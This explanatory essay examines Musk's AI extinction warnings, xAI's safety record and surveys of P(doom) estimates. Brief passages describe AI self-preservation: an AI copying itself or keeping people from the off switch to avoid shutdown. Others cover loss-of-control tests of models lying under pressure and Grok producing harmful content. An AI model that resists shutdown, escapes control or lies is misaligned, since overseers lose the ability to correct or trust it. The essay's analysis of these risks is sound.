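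In August 2024 Musk went further by backing California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and made those developers liable for failures. The bill would have applied to xAI. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

*Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) reports that at the Senate forum in September 2023, Musk raised particular concerns about data centres big enough to be seen from space. The next year, xAI built one of the world's largest AI computing centres in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months. He named it Colossus, which is also the name of a supercomputer that takes over the world in a 1970 film.

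xAI has a published safety policy. It released a draft in February 2025 and the finished version in August, about three months after its own deadline. One of its tests for loss of control uses MASK, a set of questions that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it believes. The policy allows xAI to release a model if it lies less than half the time. That at least is a number outsiders can check, but it is a strange standard for a company that says truth is its route to safety. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #132 Part 2*, called the policy a "no good very bad framework" under the heading "Safety Third at xAI".

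xAI's safety practices have drawn complaints too. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, a day after the MechaHitler episode, without a safety report, and published one only in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with xAI, called this irresponsible. The Future of Life Institute, which is not a competitor, gave xAI a D that summer in its index of AI companies' safety. The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company scored above a D for its planning to control superhuman AI. In January 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after Grok made sexualised images of real women and children. A company that can't stop its chatbot from producing such images is unlikely to be ahead of its rivals on the harder problem of controlling superhuman AI, though the images themselves don't make extinction more likely.

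Musk did recruit one well-known critic, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and became an adviser to xAI when it launched. The Press Herald reported that he took a salary of $1 so that he would have no incentive to soften his criticism.

### The OpenAI trial and the 2026 slowdown

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and took the stand in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Roytburg reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and repeated his contrast between *Star Trek* and *The Terminator*. The judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Musk was under oath, but his testimony adds little because he had been saying the same thing voluntarily for 12 years and it helped his case.

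Musk also admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" were. These are documents in which AI companies describe a model's risks and test results, and *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* points out that his own company issues them. Perhaps only the phrase was unfamiliar, since most companies call them system cards or model cards. But someone who had started a lab to make AI safer would probably have recognised the phrase.

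The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, because he had filed them too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict neither vindicates nor refutes his account of OpenAI.

In July he told The Economist that even if a stop button existed, people probably shouldn't press it. In September he backed a call for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as did Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The two positions are compatible, since AI development can slow without stopping, but he sounded much keener on slowing in September than in July.

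SpaceX, which merged with xAI in early 2026, has also promised to set up an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The pause letter's requests included independent audits. But the commitment is voluntary and five other companies also made it, so it is weak evidence about Musk in particular.

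### Three readings of his conduct

OpenAI's lawyers think Musk's warnings serve his business. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, they told the jury that he was nursing "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle and that the suit was a tactic to slow a rival. The timing in 2023 fits this view, since he founded a competitor in secret and then signed a letter that would have stopped OpenAI but not him. His demand for more than $150 billion in damages fits it too. But commercial interest doesn't easily explain why he was warning about AI in 2014, when he had no lab to promote, or why he supported a bill that would have bound xAI. In 2023 Altman called Musk a "jerk" but said he cared about the future of AI and humanity. By the trial, Altman was accusing him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit xAI.

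Musk said in July 2023 that AI was coming anyway and he would rather take part. That fits "futile", and it can also fit his support for a slowdown. Suppose he most wanted everyone to slow down, but preferred everyone racing to stopping alone. He could then, without hypocrisy, start a lab because the others were racing, sign a letter asking everyone to pause, and back a slowdown once the leaders of rival labs did too. But the head of a company that is behind would rank the options in the same order for purely commercial reasons.

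He may also believe that xAI makes a catastrophe less likely. Whether that could be true depends on how much safer xAI is than its rivals, and on how much risk it adds by making the race more intense. Let *p* be the chance that xAI builds superintelligence first, *a* the chance of catastrophe if it does, *b* the chance if a rival does, and *s* the extra risk from having another competitor, for example because everyone cuts testing to keep up. If xAI stays out, the risk is *b*. If it joins:

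risk = p × a + (1 − p) × b + s

Joining lowers the risk only if p × (b − a) is greater than *s*. Take 20% for *b*, the top of Musk's range, and assume that xAI is twice as safe, at 10%, and has a one-in-four chance of winning:

Extra competition adds 1 point: 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% + 1% = 18.5%

Extra competition adds 4 points: 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% + 4% = 21.5%

xAI lowers the risk in one case and raises it in the other, and the break-even point is 2.5 points. If xAI is no safer than its rivals, nothing offsets the risk it adds.

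Musk would probably reply that *s* is negative, because two dominant AI companies are more dangerous than three, but his own history suggests otherwise. He helped start OpenAI to make Google's lead less dangerous, and ChatGPT then pushed Google to move faster. Within eight years, OpenAI had also led to two more competitors: Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, and Musk's own xAI.

xAI's safety record counts against the idea that it lowers the risk, but much less against the idea that Musk *believes* it does. He sees several of his companies as protecting humanity. He told the jury that the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was AI safety, and called SpaceX "life insurance for life as we know it". He may well mean it, but a man who finds a humanity-saving reason for each company he wants to run will find one for an AI lab too.

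Musk could have all of these motives at once, and any one of them would explain most of what he did. A worried man, a fatalist and an opportunist could all have founded xAI, warned about AI and called for rules that bind everyone. His support for SB 1047 does the most to distinguish these motives, because the bill could have imposed real costs on xAI, but he only had to write one post on his own platform. Holding back a finished model until outsiders had tested it, while competitors released theirs, would be much stronger evidence that he puts safety ahead of winning.

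## Other people's judgements: the reactions and how his figure compares

Hardly anyone replied when Musk said the chance of AI destroying humanity was "not zero". A big public argument about AI and extinction started within weeks, but it was mostly with other people, and Musk was mentioned as just one of many who were worried.

### The coverage in May 2023

The Hill's *Musk* (2023) mentioned the destruction of humanity in its headline, and Axios quoted most of Musk's answer about AI in an item that a blog reposted as *Word* (2023). Most other outlets focused on parts of the CNBC interview that were more likely to anger readers. Salon's *Elon Musk defends Soros attack, rejects white supremacy claims* (2023) covered his tweets about the financier George Soros. Fortune published Hetzner's *Has Elon Musk become a risk to his own investors?* (2023), on whether those tweets endangered Tesla's shareholders,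 and Berger's *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT* (2023), on his mistakes at OpenAI. Even CNBC's own write-up, which the Albany Advertiser carried in Australia, had a headline about Tesla, Twitter and tweeting.

No prominent reply to Musk's "not zero" remark has turned up, which isn't very surprising, since the remark gives an opponent almost nothing to deny. The people who answered him directly were responding to other claims. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNBC that it was "factually not correct" that his company controlled OpenAI, as Business Insider reported. Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, rejected Musk's view that working from home is immoral, according to Fortune (2023).

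Musk's remarks also competed for attention with Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on the day of the CNBC interview. Altman appeared alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). When a senator asked about his worst fear, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that this wasn't really an answer, and Altman then said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". He added, as quoted in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Axios covered both men in the same item. Altman's half was arguably the bigger news, because Musk had been giving similar warnings since 2014 and Altman was running the company that made ChatGPT.

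### The extinction statement and its critics

On 30 May, a week after Musk's second interview, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bill Gates, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk was not among them, though he had signed the pause letter, which the lab chiefs had not. His absence probably means little, given what he had been saying all month. The lab chiefs' choice is easier to explain, because the statement didn't require them to stop anything.

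Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not share their fears about AI. At a press event in Paris on 13 June, he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years, but he thought people who expect a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. An AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, he said, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He added that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe either, yet turbojets became very safe.

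The usual answer to the off-switch argument is that an AI doesn't need human nature to resist being turned off. Almost any goal is easier to reach while the system is running, so a capable AI has a reason to copy itself elsewhere or keep people away from the switch. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 35% thought people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Safety researchers disagreed with this most strongly, but only about ten took part, mostly from a single fellowship.

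"You just don't build it" works only if whoever notices the danger can also stop everyone else from building it. The turbojet comparison is better, but engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, which is possible only if someone is left to investigate. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue.

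Another group of critics thought the subject was a distraction. Mollman quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, calling it "an absurd use of our time" to keep debating extinction by a superintelligence. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, objected that the people raising the alarm had invested billions in the same companies. She and others wanted attention on harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

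Some evidence supports him. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk didn't make people less worried about bias or misinformation. But the experiments didn't cover legislatures, and it is harder for a legislature to pass two bills than for a reader to worry about two things.

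### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Musk's 10 to 20% is higher than most groups' estimates and lower than some. The groups were rarely answering the same question.

| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | June to October 2022 | Chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts |
| 119 chief executives | June 2023 | Could AI destroy humanity, and how soon? | 8% said in 5 years, 34% in 10, 58% never |
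| 655 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| 111 AI experts | Published in 2025 | Do people generally overstate catastrophic risks? | 43% agreed |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Published in March 2026 | Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median between 40% and 60% |
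| 111 national security professionals | Published in September 2026 | Do the odds of catastrophe reach your limit for pursuing US leadership in AI? | 61% said yes |

The researchers' survey is the most useful comparison. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Each person who got an extinction question saw one of three versions at random. One asked how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or to disempower it just as permanently and severely, and the median answer was 5%. The version in the table added the 100-year limit. The third replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%.

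Extinction from losing control of AI shouldn't get higher odds than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways those advances could end in extinction. No individual respondent was inconsistent, since nobody saw both versions of the question, but randomly chosen groups of this size should roughly agree. The respondents work with probabilities for a living, yet their answers have the same fault as Musk's odds.

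Between 41% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance, so Musk's 10% is a little above the median. His 20% is at about the 75th percentile. The comparison slightly understates his concern, because the researchers' outcome includes disempowerment that people survive, while he usually gave his figure for annihilation. His answer to their question might have to be much higher, since he told The Economist that humans will probably not be in charge in ten years.

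The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting politics and economics, along with specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then spent months arguing in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning, but this barely changed their forecasts. Musk's 20% is more than 50 times the superforecasters' median. Even with the most extreme tenth of answers excluded, the forecasts ranged from under one in a million to 37%.

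Superforecasters have since done badly at predicting AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. People can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone, and the institute found no link between accuracy on the short-range questions and views on extinction. But a forecast for 2100 that depends on slow progress should be reconsidered.

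The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a different panel, which rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of historical importance. The panel's superforecasters raised their average rating from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. About 70% of them still expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. The results don't include an extinction estimate.

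The Yale survey of chief executives got the most startling headline and deserves the least weight. Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld held the event online, and Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports that more than 250 leaders attended. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* covers the 119 who responded. The 42% is the share of executives who said AI could destroy humanity, not the probability that it will. An executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully say that AI has the potential to do so.

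The executives also answered a second question, on whether talk of AI catastrophe is overstated, and 58% said it isn't. Yet 58% had said that AI could never destroy humanity. If the same people answered both, the two groups must overlap:

58% + 58% − 100% = 16%

So at least one in six respondents said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the talk of catastrophe is not overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or may have answered too quickly.

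The results of the 2026 surveys mostly reflect who took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted its question from the researchers' survey and found a median about ten times as high, before the Harvard event began. The paper attributes the difference first to self-selection, but also mentions a change in the wording and two more years of AI progress. Self-selection is even clearer among the 59 safety leaders, because people who think the risk is tiny don't usually choose careers in AI safety.

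*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 61% of respondents to its national security survey put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold. The result can't be turned into odds, because one respondent's threshold might be 1% and another's 30%. But it suggests that many people who work on national security think the race is already too dangerous by their own standards.

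### Why individual estimates don't line up

Musk credited Hinton when he first gave his figure, and news stories now often print their numbers together. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, in The Conversation, gives Hinton's figure as a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. Musk has rarely given a time limit. Hinton has also said that his own impression is above 50%, and that he lowers it to 10 to 20% to allow for the opinions of people who are less worried. If Musk took his figure from Hinton, it already includes that adjustment, and the two figures are not independent estimates.

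Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists this next to Hinton's figure, but things can go really badly without everyone dying. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His estimate is the closest match to the odds Musk gave Ted Cruz, which were also for annihilation within about ten years.

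Others have also described the risk without giving a figure, as Musk did in 2023. Altman has called it big enough to take seriously, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said only that it is above zero. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune in August 2026, "It's not zero. Anything beyond that is just me guessing." The disagreement with Musk's predictions mentioned in the article's headline is over his claim that money won't matter by 2036. On extinction, she gave the same answer he gave Faber. She had also signed the 2023 statement, so "not zero" doesn't imply that she finds the risk negligible.

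A widely used online list of P(doom) estimates puts all these people in one column. It gives Musk "c. 10–20%" with no date and no outcome, so a reader can't tell whether the number is from 2024 or 2026, or whether it is for AI "going bad" or for everyone dying. Two better-documented entries show how misleading the column can be:

- Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher who joined its board in September 2026: 50%
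- Evan Hubinger: above 10%

Christiano looks about five times as pessimistic. But his 50%, from 2023, is the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That covers many futures with people still in them, and it assumes that someone builds the AI. His figure for extinction, on the same assumption, is about 20%. Hubinger's is for extinction by about 2036, whether or not anyone has built powerful AI by then. To compare them, Christiano's 20% has to be multiplied by the chance that powerful AI arrives early enough. If that chance is one half:

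0.5 × 20% = 10%

On that assumption the two men roughly agree, though Hubinger may be more pessimistic, since he said "greater than". The one half is only an illustration. Christiano has also given other numbers. In *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, Bove (2023) reports that range for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The range matches Musk's figure but refers to yet another outcome.

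### Too low, or baseless

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Business Insider in 2024 that Musk's 10 to 20% was too conservative. He thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, because the safeguards would have to work every time, forever, and a single failure could be the last. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the arithmetic supports him:

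Chance of surviving 500 years: 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

But the risk may not stay the same. If it starts at 10% a year and halves every year, because people get better at controlling AI or the AI helps them, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. So Yampolskiy needs to show that the risk won't fall quickly, not just that forever is a long time.

His own figure varies between sources. Field gives 99%, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99%, and the online list goes up to 99.999999%. The lowest figure leaves humanity a one-in-100 chance, compared with one in 100 million for the highest, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would distinguish between them.

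Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all such numbers are too unreliable for governments to use. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from the record of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. There is no such record for extinction by AI and no agreed theory of it, so they argue that a P(doom) is a feeling expressed as a number. Hinton, who gives such odds himself, more or less agrees. He told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

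The evidence on wording supports the critics. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, roughly the gap between 10% and one in ten million. The low estimates came from people who had first seen example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers' estimates probably vary less with wording, but the difference between Musk's 10% and his 20% is still too small to read much into.

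Refusing to give a number doesn't get rid of the problem, though. A government that does nothing about the risk of extinction from AI is acting as if the chance is very small, and it has no record or theory to support that either. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of odds. Outside testing of new models would be worth having whether the chance is 1% or 20%. A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify at 1%, so that decision still depends on a guess about the odds.

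Hubinger gave his estimate while backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 110 million views. Axios observed that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but people outside hear it as a safety alarm. Musk had been giving odds at least that high for two and a half years without causing a comparable panic. The reaction to Hubinger was probably stronger largely because of his job and his admission that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.
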